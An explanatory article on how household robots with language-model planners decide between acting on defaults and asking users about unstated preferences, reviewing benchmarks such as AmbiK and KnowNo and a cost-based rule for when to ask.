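# When a household robot should act on a default and when it should ask about personal preference

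## What does a household command leave the robot to decide?

A household robot does domestic chores, such as cleaning, tidying and serving food, in response to commands in ordinary language. These commands tend to be short. If someone gets up from supper and says, "Clear the table and pour me some juice," another person would know roughly what to do, but the command leaves at least four things open: whether to rinse the plates before loading the dishwasher, which cupboard the clean glasses go in, whether to keep the leftovers or throw them away, and how much juice to pour. Each of these is a *gap*, a choice that the command leaves open and that the robot must settle to carry it out. The robot can use a *default*, the option it takes when nobody has told it otherwise, or ask the user a *clarifying question* before it acts. Asking about all four gaps would be tiresome, but a robot that never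 asks will eventually throw away food that someone wanted to keep.

In October 2026 Frandino, in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported for Reuters that a San Francisco company was offering house cleaning by humanoid robots. The service costs $30 an hour and still depends on a remote human operator, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. People who hand over a chore do not want to dictate it. Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, a benchmark in which a software agent makes breakfast for users whose preferences it does not know, point out that breaking a chore into unambiguous steps is tedious. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how robots learn what people value, starts from the premise that working memory is limited, so a person attends closely to some features of a task and leaves others underspecified.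 Speakers also leave out whatever they expect the listener to fill in from shared knowledge.

Household commands often omit the same kinds of detail. *ZeroHero* (2026), which trains small language models to act in a simulated home, lists three: destination, treatment and number of objects. In the supper-table example, the cupboard is a missing destination, the rinsing is a missing treatment and the juice is a missing amount. For the leftovers, both treatment and destination are missing.

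Whether a command leaves the robot something to decide depends on the room as much as on the words. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of kitchen commands for testing robots, defines an instruction as ambiguous if, given the surroundings, at least one step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. By this definition, "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a kitchen with several cups but not in a kitchen with one. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a method for deciding whether a robot should execute, question or refuse a command, counts a command as ambiguous only if its competing readings lead to different robot actions. It also distinguishes ambiguous commands from unsafe ones and from infeasible ones, such as a request for juice in a home that has none.

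### From a sentence to motor commands

In many recent robots, what a command leaves out is filled in by a *language-model planner*, a language model that turns a spoken or written command into a sequence of robot actions. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. The planner takes the user's command and pictures from the robot's cameras, and writes one short instruction, such as "pick up the cup". A second model uses that instruction, the pictures and the positions of the robot's joints to produce the next batch of movements. The planner runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks. Shi and colleagues cut their training demonstrations into skills that generally last one to three seconds, so clearing a whole table takes many of these instructions.

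The second model needs them because it cannot cope with the user's own sentence. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) puts this formally. A motor policy π maps the robot's observations O and an instruction from a set S to motor actions:

π : O × S → A_motor

The policy is reliable for only part of what people say to robots, namely short, concrete instructions about things in view. "Fill the blue glass halfway" may be one of these, but "Some juice" probably isn't.

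The planner therefore has to replace each vague phrase with a specific one, even when nothing in the command supports the choice. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes how Hi Robot breaks "make me a sandwich" into steps such as "pick up two slices" and "place cheese between them". The user didn't mention cheese or the number of slices. Even if the robot ignores a detail the command leaves out, its actions still settle that detail. When it pours juice, it fills the glass to some level, and when it loads a plate into the dishwasher, the plate is either rinsed or unrinsed.

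The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two other systems that, like Hi Robot, plan a task as well as carry it out. In π0.5, a single model predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then the movements for it. Gemini Robotics 1.5 has a separate model for planning.

Robots learn some defaults in training that nobody chose. To train the Hi Robot planner, Shi and colleagues showed a vision-language model a scene and a skill the robot had performed there, such as picking up a KitKat. The model then invented a request that could have led to it, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" A planner trained on such pairs learns what people mean by indirect requests. Presumably it also becomes more likely to choose whichever sweets the human demonstrators happened to pick up.

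### Four sources of an answer

The right answer to a gap in a command might come from a convention, a household habit, a standing preference or a one-off wish. A *convention* is a way of doing things that most people in a culture share and seldom state. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of washing vegetables for a salad. A robot need not ask whether to do this, because people generally take it for granted, and anyone who wants the vegetables unwashed has to say so. A *household habit* is a regular way of doing things in one home. For example, a robot can't work out from general knowledge of kitchens that this family keeps its glasses to the left of the sink. A *standing preference* is a wish of one user that she means to hold on later occasions too. A *one-off wish* holds only for the present occasion.

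Habits and standing preferences are easy to confuse because both appear as regular patterns. A habit belongs to the home and can persist even if nobody is attached to it, while a standing preference belongs to a person, and two people in the same home may have opposite ones.

Standing preferences also come with conditions. Patel and colleagues invented 16 users with an average of 14.25 preferences each, about 5.5 of which apply to any one breakfast task. The preferences concern the variety of an ingredient (non-dairy milk), extras to add or leave out, the order of steps (cereal before milk), the utensil, where to serve the meal and how to prepare it. One preference is, roughly, to use the espresso machine if there is one and otherwise make pour-over coffee. A robot that had stored only "espresso machine" would have no preference to follow in a kitchen without one.

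The supper command can leave gaps of all four kinds at once. In a simple case a convention answers for the leftovers, a habit for the cupboard, a standing preference for the rinsing, and the user's thirst that evening for the juice. Nothing ties a gap to one source, however. In one imagined home the answers could run as follows:

| Gap | Convention | Household habit | Standing preference | One-off wish |
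|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse the plates? | Scrape off the scraps | Rinse everything, because the dishwasher is old | Wash her handmade plates by hand | Leave them to soak tonight |
| Which cupboard for the glasses? | Some cupboard, no particular one | Left of the sink | Her own glass on the low shelf | Leave them out, guests are coming |
| Keep the leftovers? | Keep untouched food, bin half-eaten food | Scraps go into the compost tub | Never keep fish overnight | Save the rice for tomorrow's lunch |
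| How much juice? | Most of a glass | The small glasses in the evening | Half a glass | A full glass after a long run |

When two entries in the same row conflict, the more particular one normally wins. If the user wants a full glass of juice tonight, that overrides both her usual half glass and what most people drink. But the particular answers are also the ones a robot is least likely to know beforehand. A language model can learn conventions from its training text, but learning habits takes observation of the home, and learning standing preferences takes some history with the user. A one-off wish may show only in what she says or does that evening, and a robot that records it as a standing preference will pour too much juice the next day.

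Research on ambiguous commands often leaves out this history. Ivanova and colleagues do so deliberately in AmbiK, to compare methods fairly. AmbiK counts "Put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous in a room with several cups, even though a real user might have just asked for the ceramic one. Results on such a test are relevant to conventions and the decision to ask, but we can learn little from them about habits and remembered preferences.

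### Caring and indifference

The robot can find out some things without asking the user, such as whether there is juice in the fridge. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of household planning, separates world constraints, which limit what anyone can do in the home, from user constraints, which limit the robot to methods the user finds acceptable. If only one cupboard has room for the glasses, a world constraint determines where they go.

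The user cares about only some of the choices that remain open. She cares about a choice if she thinks at least one option is worse than another, and she is indifferent if she would be equally content with any of them, as most people are between two identical glasses.

A question about something the command leaves open can be justified only if the user cares how it is settled. If she is indifferent, every answer leads to a result she values equally, and the interruption still takes her time. This follows from any rule that weighs the expected gain from an answer against the burden of asking, as the value-of-information policies in Derner's overview do. AmbiK's definition of ambiguity includes the same idea by mentioning undesirable consequences, but one of its examples doesn't fit well. AmbiK treats a request to pour coffee into "a mug", when a ceramic mug and a glass mug are both available,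 as a case for asking because preferences vary and are hard to predict, yet a person who would happily drink from either gains nothing from the question.

A robot cannot tell from a command alone whether the speaker cares how it is carried out. *Distill* (2026), a paper on inferring what people mean when they instruct robots, uses the example of "clean the spill" in a room with several cleaning supplies. The speaker may have a firm view about which of them is safe on her wooden floor, or no view at all, and she would use the same words in either case.

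*Asking Smarter Questions* offers a way to tell the cases apart when a person has demonstrated the task. In the paper's example, a user shows the robot how to move a coffee mug and largely overlooks the mug's distance from anyone nearby. From her demonstrations, the robot sorts the task's features into those she taught well, those she left underspecified and those that are irrelevant to her. It then sets a Gaussian prior, an initial bell-shaped estimate of how much each feature matters to her. The estimate is confident for the well-taught features, close to zero for the irrelevant ones and flat for the underspecified ones, which might matter a great deal or hardly at all. The robot directs its questions at these underspecified features. A single spoken command gives a robot far less information for sorting features than demonstrations do.

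A person can also be partly indifferent. She may accept either of two cupboards but dislike a third that she cannot reach. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) handles this case with a *simulated user*, a language model given a list of a person's preferences and told to answer the robot as that person would. If the person is flexible, the simulated user picks an option arbitrarily but adds that she is usually flexible and names the options she would accept. This reply might spare her later questions about the same choice. But a robot that picked one of the acceptable cupboards every evening would have served her just as well without asking.

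AdaPlanBench suggests what users are likely to care about. People usually object to something that comes with using an object, such as sharpness, high heat, noise or mess, and seldom to the object itself. A user who doesn't care which of two dishwasher programmes the robot selects may still have a strong opinion about running the loud one at eleven at night.

### Four options and three positions

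When a command leaves something unstated, the robot can follow a convention, such as scraping the plates, throwing out half-eaten food or filling a glass most of the way. The robot doesn't need to know the user to do this, but it will get things wrong for anyone whose wishes are unusual. Some researchers rule out this approach for that reason or a similar one. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids the model interpreting a user's instruction from making biased assumptions about the user's intent or preferences. The prompt also tells the model to treat left-handed and right-handed users as equally likely, although right-handed people are a large majority.

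A robot with some history in the home can act on a learned habit instead. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) traces a case in a living room with a lamp, a television and a microwave. The user, who earlier had the agent put a book on the table, calls from the far end of the room, and the agent hears only "Could you switch on". In a pattern from her past commands, a request about something like a book comes before one about something like a lamp. This pattern and the agent's other cues favor the lamp over the next most likely object by enough that the agent switches it on without asking. The illustration is persuasive, but it is a single trace and does not establish how often such a pattern would mislead the agent when she wanted the television.

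The robot can also ask first. In ADAPT, asking a question is an action like opening a cabinet or pouring milk, so the planner has to choose it over continuing the task. Patel and colleagues, citing work from 2023, observe that language models tend to assume what users prefer when they could ask. *ZeroHero* counters this tendency with a prompt that tells the expert model to ask for missing information instead of guessing, using simple questions such as "Where should I put it?" The model can ask only within a fixed budget and has to act once that runs out.

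Finally, the robot can act and accept *correction*, meaning whatever the user says or does after the robot has acted on a wrong guess. Hi Robot supports this by rerunning its planner as soon as a user interjects "that's not trash" or "leave it alone", using the new remark and the current camera images. The user can later signal that the robot may return to its earlier task. A robot that acts on a convention or a habit can also accept correction, but here the robot acts on a weak guess and relies on the user to catch a mistake. This suits the juice, because the user can watch it rising in the glass, but it suits the leftovers only if she is still in the kitchen.

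There are three positions on when the robot should act and when it should ask. One is that it should act when a wrong guess would do little harm and its effects would be easy to undo, and ask otherwise. Another is that it should act when it can confidently predict what people in general, or this household in particular, would choose, and ask where choices vary. The third is that it should act on what it has already learned about this user, and ask where it has learned nothing.

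The three criteria often agree, and none of them gives the robot a reason to ask about two identical glasses. They differ over which cupboard a glass belongs in. A misplaced glass is easy to move, so a robot judging by risk should just pick a cupboard. A robot judging by predictability should ask if it is new to the home, because no convention fixes which cupboard a family uses. A robot judging by prior knowledge should ask on its first evening but not on its thirtieth. With the leftover rice, a robot judging by risk should ask, or else put it in the fridge, since food thrown away can't be recovered. A robot judging by predictability could throw the rice out in a household that nearly always does, so it might occasionally throw out rice that somebody wanted for lunch.

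## Which gaps do people expect a robot to fill without asking?

Someone who asks a friend to make toast would be puzzled if the friend asked whether to use the toaster, but not if the friend asked whether to use white or brown bread. Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK around this difference. AmbiK sorts kitchen commands by the kind of knowledge needed to fill the gap, and gives each kind a rule about whether a robot should ask.

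AmbiK contains 1,000 pairs of English commands, with each pair set in an imaginary kitchen. One command in each pair leaves a gap, and the other is nearly identical but does not. In a pair about honey, the kitchen has a glass storage container and a plastic one. The clear command names the glass container, while the ambiguous one says only "the food storage container". Each pair also comes with a list of the objects in the kitchen, a clarifying question with its answer, and a plan for each command. Because the two commands differ so little, a robot that asks about the ambiguous one and carries out the clear one has probably noticed the gap.

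To make the kitchens, the team listed more than 750 foods and kitchen items, grouped similar ones, and drew items at random from a few groups at a time. Every kitchen also has a fridge, oven, table, microwave, dishwasher, sink and tea kettle. The language model Mistral wrote a clear command for each kitchen, and ChatGPT rewrote it in three ways, leaving open a preference in one version, a piece of common sense in another and a point of kitchen safety in the third. Three annotators from the team kept the most natural version for each kitchen and corrected it where necessary. They report agreement of over 95%.

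In the finished dataset, 42% of the pairs concern preferences, 42.5% common sense and 15.5% safety. These shares don't measure how often real commands leave each kind of gap. Safety commands were the hardest to collect, so annotators had instructions to look at the safety version first and choose it whenever it sounded adequate, even if they preferred the preference version. Without that instruction, the safety share would presumably have been even smaller.

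### Three kinds of knowledge

The rule for preferences is the simplest, since the robot should always ask. When the user wants her coffee in "a mug", for example, the robot can't tell from the kitchen or from general knowledge whether she would prefer the ceramic mug or the glass one.

The robot should seldom ask when common sense can fill the gap. If a user asks for toast without naming an appliance, the robot should assume she means the toaster. If she wants two eggs cracked into the blender and the kitchen has both chicken and goose eggs, it should use the chicken eggs. Under the annotators' instructions, common sense also includes knowledge of size and ordinary use. The "it" in "put it in the small pot" is more likely to be an egg than a kilogram of potatoes, and the "it" in "wash it" is hardly ever the microwave.

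Almost the same rule applies to safety gaps. A user who wants buffalo wings heated up doesn't say which plate to use, and the robot should pick a microwave-safe one. Ivanova and colleagues keep these cases separate, and are more tolerant of obvious questions in them, because a wrong choice could hurt someone or damage the robot. But their scoring penalizes a question about the plate as much as one about the toaster.

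The kind of gap a command leaves is not always obvious. According to the annotators' instructions, washing the vegetables for a salad could be a matter of safety, common sense or preference, since somebody might in theory want them unwashed. The instructions tell annotators to imagine a stranger saying "make a salad". If they would not ask the stranger about washing, the gap is not a preference. This test separates preferences from the other two kinds but doesn't separate safety from common sense, which can be hard to tell apart. The dataset's documentation uses one command, to heat some water and make a cup of black tea, as a safety example in one place and a common-sense example in another.

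### Silence as evidence

Ivanova and colleagues justify the rules with an argument from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described the principles, or maxims, that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Speakers give as much information as the purpose requires (quantity), say what they believe to be true (quality), keep to the point (relation) and express themselves clearly (manner).

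Applied to robots, the argument assumes that people talk to a robot nearly as they talk to one another. A cooperative speaker who wanted something unusual would mention it, because otherwise the listener would do the usual thing. So the robot can wash the salad vegetables without asking and leave anyone who wants them unwashed to say so.

How often a robot's default is wrong depends on how many people with unusual preferences mention them, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 5 people in 100 want their vegetables unwashed, and that nine in ten of those would say so. Of 100 people asking for a salad, on average 95 want washed vegetables and don't mention it, 4.5 ask for unwashed ones, and 0.5 want them unwashed but don't say so. A robot that washes the vegetables unless told otherwise will be wrong in 0.5 of the 95.5 cases where it hears nothing, or about 0.5%. If only one in ten of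 the people who want unwashed vegetables would say so, it will be wrong in 4.5 of 99.5 such cases, or about 4.5%. That is hardly better than the 5% error rate it would have if it washed the vegetables every time, whatever people said.

The speaker's silence is therefore informative only if she knows what the robot will do when she says nothing. A guest often doesn't know, so if she asks the robot to clear the table in a house where all leftovers go into the compost, she has no reason to add "but keep the rice", because it hasn't occurred to her that the robot would compost it.

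People from different cultures can similarly misread what others leave unsaid. In the tea example, the robot asks whether it may heat the water in the microwave, and the correct answer in AmbiK is that this isn't safe and it should use the kettle. Many people microwave water for tea and would not think it unusual. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that their commands reflect the English language and particular kitchen norms, and that the dataset may not suit people with other culinary practices.

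Disability raises a different problem. A woman whose hands shake may know that people usually fill a glass most of the way, and she can tell the robot to stop at half. The robot can still infer from her silence that she wants the usual amount, but she has to speak up every time she wants a drink, while someone with steady hands never does. If speaking is also hard for her, the rule puts most of the work on the person least able to do it. AmbiK can't measure this burden because it leaves out any earlier conversation in which she could have given the robot a standing instruction.

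Another assumption, which the AmbiK experiments don't test, is that people talk to robots as they talk to people. This seems plausible for an order like "make a salad". But a speaker has a much better idea of what another adult knows about kitchens than of what a robot knows, so she may explain things the robot didn't need to hear and leave out things it did. Even people sometimes need clarification from each other. According to earlier research that Ivanova and colleagues cite, clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation but 11% of interactions in which one party follows the other's instructions.

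### Must the robot always ask about preferences?

The rule that a robot should always ask about preferences is harder to defend than the rule about common sense. It treats every choice of mug as one the user cares about, and AmbiK contains no evidence that she does. Mistral wrote the clear commands, including the coffee command that names the ceramic mug. When ChatGPT removed the word "ceramic", that mug remained the correct answer, even though no real user had wanted it.

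All the ambiguous commands in AmbiK have a single intended answer, so the dataset has no users who would be happy either way. Ivanova and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a real request like "Bring me something sweet" could have several valid meanings. They also criticize an earlier dataset for counting requests like "cook something delicious" as ambiguous. They argue that such a request is merely underspecified, because it has many right answers and the robot can find one without talking to anyone. This objection seems correct, but it applies equally well to a request to pour coffee into a mug.

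Grice's argument also counts against the rule. A cooperative user who knows there are two mugs and cares which one she gets would say so. Her silence suggests she doesn't mind, just as her silence about the vegetables suggests she wants them washed. Ivanova and colleagues use the argument to excuse the robot from asking about conventions but don't apply it to preferences.

The wording of a command can help the robot decide whether to ask. "A mug" suggests that any mug will do, whereas "the food storage container" suggests that the speaker has one container in mind and has perhaps forgotten the other. The honey command therefore gives the robot a better reason to ask than the coffee command does, although AmbiK classifies both as preferences. Wording is only a clue, because a user who always drinks from the ceramic mug might say "a mug" and expect the robot to know which one.

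Derner came to a similar view of the mugs when he reused AmbiK's preference commands to test CATWAY. He left out 55 pairs that offered a choice between interchangeable tableware, cookware, containers or tools differing only in material or size, because he thought a sensible assistant would pick one and act. He also judged the ambiguous commands from these pairs without seeing the intended label, and chose to carry out 45, ask about nine and decline one. He judged a sample of 40 ambiguous commands from other preference pairs in the same way, and chose to ask, as intended, in 36 cases.

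These are one person's judgements, and he had an exclusion rule in mind, but they still make it hard to argue that a robot should always ask about preferences. Derner's own rule looks too broad in places, since some people won't store food in plastic and so care what the honey container is made of. Size can matter too, but common sense can often settle it. If the chopped cabbage won't fit in the small mixing bowl, the robot should use the large one.

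A better version of the preference rule would have the robot ask only when the options differ in a way that people commonly care about. The robot would then need to know which differences matter to people, which is a kind of common sense. It can know that people are often particular about milk, and seldom about which of two identical spoons they get, without knowing which milk this user prefers.

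### How language-model planners did

Ivanova and colleagues tested five methods of deciding when to ask. KnowNo has a language model propose several next actions, discards the implausible ones and asks the user when more than one remains. LAP does the same but also considers whether each action is possible in the robot's kitchen. LofreeCP judges plausibility mainly from how often the model repeats an answer and how similar its answers are. In Binary, a simpler method, the model names one action and labels it certain or uncertain. No Help never asks.

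The table shows the percentage of commands the robot would have asked about under selected methods and models. The first row shows the behavior that earns a perfect score.

| Method and model | Clear commands | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| LAP, Llama 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
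| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34 | 24 | 40 | 26 |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22 | 18 | 27 | 19 |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 81 |

None of these combinations asked noticeably more about preferences than about anything else. Some never asked, one almost always did, and KnowNo with Llama 3 asked about half the time, with no clear pattern. LofreeCP with either GPT model asked most about common sense and least about preferences, roughly the reverse of what the rules require.

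When the robot doesn't ask, it also has to get the conventions right. To measure this, Ivanova and colleagues listed keywords that the correct action should contain and counted how many appeared in the planner's proposals. With the Binary method, GPT-4 covered 69% of the keywords for clear commands, 46% for common sense, 37% for safety and 33% for preferences. Keyword counts probably miss some correct answers that are worded differently. But if a planner does pick the wrong plate this often, it shouldn't fill safety gaps without asking, even when the user is sure that anyone would know which plate to use.

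No Help's score of zero on this measure with every model looks doubtful. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a planner's single best guess is not enough, but Binary also relies on a single best guess, obtained with the same prompt, so the zeros may well come from the scoring.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023 or earlier and Llama 3 from 2024, so the scores of all four models are a poor guide to a robot that someone might buy now. Two studies from 2026 used AmbiK's preference commands with newer models.

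Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, invented a user with consistent tastes and had four models choose the option this user would want. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. Without information about the user, they chose correctly 50.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, even though GPT-5-nano is much smaller than Opus. When the models had rules about the user's tastes, drawn from a short conversation with a simulated user, the average rose to 83.3%. This supports the distinction between preferences and common sense. A more capable model may well have better common sense about toasters and plates, but it can't work out which of two acceptable options a stranger likes. The experiment required the models to choose, so it does not show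 whether they would have recognized when to ask.

Derner tested this with three small current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4. He asked each model ten times whether a command was clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. His household test mixes AmbiK with other sources, but all 87 of its ambiguous commands are AmbiK preference commands, and the number a model missed can be calculated from the penalties he reports. After a short reasoning step, GPT-6 Luna called 142 commands clear all ten times. Five of them were not clear, and carrying out all 142 would have incurred 25 penalty points. Derner assigns 5 points for carrying out an ambiguous command, so all five must have been ambiguous.

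By the same arithmetic, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 8 of the 87 and Gemma 4 missed 11. Without the reasoning step, Luna missed 15, Haiku 31 and Gemma 36. So with a little reasoning, even small models now completely overlook only 6% to 13% of these gaps, though Derner had already removed the interchangeable mugs and bowls that might have given them good reason to answer "clear". When he simply told the models to choose between executing, asking and refusing, they carried out 92% of the clear household commands on average, so they weren't asking indiscriminately.

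Neither study used AmbiK's common-sense or safety commands, so their results don't show whether a current model would still ask which appliance to use for toast or put the wrong plate in the microwave.

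## How does a robot turn doubt into a decision to act or ask?

A robot that notices it doesn't know a person's preference must still decide whether its best guess is good enough to act on. Suppose it is putting away a clean glass and estimates a 60% chance that the glass belongs in the cupboard left of the sink. Some designers would have it use the same confidence threshold for every chore, acting above it and asking below it. Others would have it weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the bother of a question. It might then put the glass away at 60% confidence but ask about leftover rice at 90%, because a wrong guess about the rice could do more harm.

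### Asking whenever several options survive

KnowNo, which Ivanova and colleagues tested on AmbiK, relies on confidence alone. Ren, Dixit and colleagues built it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) with language models that are now long out of date, but researchers still use its rule and compare newer methods with it.

The robot gives a language model a text description of the scene and the user's command. The model lists four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E for anything not on the list. The program then asks the model which option is correct, and the probability the model assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. Ren and colleagues score letters instead of whole sentences because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

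The robot can't take these scores at face value, since a language model may give 0.9 to answers that are right much less often than that. Ren and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide how low an option can score and still deserve consideration. They collect N example scenarios, and a person marks the correct action in each. For example i, they compute

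κᵢ = 1 − (the score the model gave to the correct action in example i)

A large κ therefore means that the model gave the right answer a low score. The designer also chooses ε, the share of failures she will tolerate. The next step is to find q̂:

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N empirical quantile of κ₁, …, κ_N

In practice this means sorting the N values from smallest to largest and taking the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st value. When a new command x arrives, the robot keeps every action y whose score f(x)_y is high enough:

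C(x) = {y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂}

If the 341st value is 0.7, for instance, the cut-off is 0.3. If exactly one action passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the user the actions that passed and asks her to choose.

C(x) is guaranteed to contain the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds because the new command comes from the same source as the examples, so it is no more likely than they are to have an unusually high κ. If the user always picks the right action when the robot asks, the robot completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks correctly.

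This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model gives low scores to right answers, which lowers the cut-off so that more options pass. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E. The plans were still right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

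The basic guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have collected, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky set could fall short of the target. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate a little more strictly, so that the target holds for 99 in 100 such sets. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. For chores with several steps, they give each sequence the lowest score among its correct steps, so that the guarantee covers the entire chore.

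The guarantee still rests on several assumptions. New commands must resemble the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. The text must describe the objects correctly, the arm must be able to carry out whatever the planner chooses, and the user must answer accurately. Labelling 400 examples took about 1.5 hours for single steps and 4 hours for longer sequences. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot gathering such examples in the user's own home, but she would have to answer many questions before the robot could ask fewer.

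The 85% figure is also an average over all commands. A robot could meet it by handling nearly every glass correctly while mishandling half the commands of a rarer kind, such as those about leftovers.

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced the need for help by 10–24% compared with other methods. The main comparison was with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a threshold. In an office kitchen, both methods produced correct plans 87% of the time, but the robot asked in 81% of cases under the simpler rule and 67% under KnowNo. The reported 14% reduction is therefore a difference in percentage points.

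In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the planner was given only some of these preferences. With KnowNo, it planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it never asked. However, it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so a person at home would have faced questions during nearly every chore.

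### Two mugs and a bowl of rice

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the user wants her coffee in "a mug". The planner gives the ceramic mug 0.50, the glass mug 0.45 and everything else 0.05. Both mugs score above the cut-off, so the robot asks, even if the user would be happy with either. A better language model wouldn't prevent this question, because a model should give similar scores to equally good options. The robot cannot tell from those scores whether both options are good or only one is and it doesn't know which.

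Ren and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a person wants a soda and would accept either the Coke or the Sprite on the table. They calibrate on the highest-scoring acceptable action, so that the surviving set contains at least one acceptable option. This keeps the guarantee valid, but the robot still asks whenever more than one option survives and cannot detect when all of them are acceptable.

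Failing to ask when it should is a more serious mistake for the robot than interrupting its owner about a mug. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.80 to throwing out the leftover rice and 0.20 to keeping it. Only one option passes the cut-off, so the robot throws the rice away without asking, even though it estimates a one in five chance that somebody wanted it.

### Ruling defaults out

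The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also uses conformal prediction, but it is designed to ask about more of the details the user leaves out. It samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes and has a vision-language model describe each outcome. It then decides which descriptions fit the command. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to correct its movements by remote control.

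Unlike KnowNo, which calibrates on the highest-scoring acceptable option, this robot calibrates on the lowest-scoring one. This guarantees that it keeps all acceptable options with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and the stated aim is to avoid guessing what the user left unsaid. But if a user would accept two outcomes, the robot can satisfy the guarantee only by keeping both, and then it has to ask. The more reliably it keeps every acceptable option, the more often it will question users who don't mind which one it picks. For example, the designers label the command "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous, although a person would simply pick a bin.

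The scores also come from a different procedure. The model lists wishes θ that the user might have, estimates the probability of each, and judges how well each outcome y would suit each wish. The score of an outcome is the sum over these wishes:

P(y | command) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) P(θ | command)

A convention would normally influence the robot's decision through P(θ | command). For example, if a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on her "dominant-hand side", a robot that knew most people are right-handed would favour the right hole. The instruction to assume nothing about preferences or handedness prevents this, so the robot gives left and right equal weight and asks.

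There is a reasonable case for such an instruction, because a default that suits nine users in ten will be wrong for the same tenth every time, and those people may already put up with tools designed for somebody else. The procedure also stops the model from settling on the right-hand hole just because all ten sampled movements happened to end there. In tests with a cup and two bins, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with ambiguous commands (65%), compared with 10 of 20 (50%) for an earlier method that never checked the model's confidence.

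As a general rule for housework, though, the instruction goes too far. If the robot gives equal weight to every wish a user might have, it will ask whether she wants her salad vegetables washed. It will also treat harmless conventions like unfair ones, though they differ largely in how much a wrong guess would harm the person it was wrong about.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

The rule can directly include the loss from a wrong guess. Let p be the probability that the user will be content with the robot's best guess. Let L be the loss to her from a wrong guess and q the loss from a question (unrelated to q̂ above). For now, assume that her answer is always correct and that the robot then does what she wants.

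If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost is q. Asking is cheaper when

q < (1 − p)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < 1 − q/L

The robot should therefore ask when p is below 1 − q/L and act when p is above that threshold. The value of information is (1 − p)L, the amount that a perfect answer would save on average.

For the glass, suppose asking has a penalty of 1 and choosing the wrong cupboard has a penalty of 2, since the user has to hunt for the glass and move it. The confidence threshold for acting is then 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. At 60% confidence, acting has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should put the glass away. At 40%, acting has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot should ask. If asking has the same penalty as the mistake it could prevent,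 the threshold falls to zero and the robot should never ask.

The rule is much older than language models. According to Derner, Eric Horvitz's 1999 work used expected utility to set thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the software can take the next step.

This rule works for the mugs if p is the probability that the user will be content with the ceramic mug, which can be far higher than the probability that she would have chosen it. Suppose one user in five cares which mug she gets, and half of those would object to the ceramic one. Then p is 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.5 that applies if the wrong mug also has a penalty of 2, so the robot should pour the coffee. KnowNo's scores of 0.50 and 0.45 don't reflect this, because they measure how likely each mug is to be chosen.

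For the rice, suppose throwing out food the user wanted counts as a loss of 20 and asking counts as a loss of 1. The threshold for throwing it out without asking is then 0.95, so a robot that is 80% sure the user doesn't want the rice should not do so. It can also put the rice in the fridge. If the user didn't want it, they have a box to empty, a loss of perhaps 1. The expected losses are 0.2 × 20 = 4 for throwing the rice away, 1 for asking and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for keeping it. The robot should therefore keep the rice without asking, even though it thinks the user probably doesn't want it. A robot that has only the threshold for its most likely guess will sometimes ask when a cautious default would have a lower expected loss.

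### Answers that may be wrong

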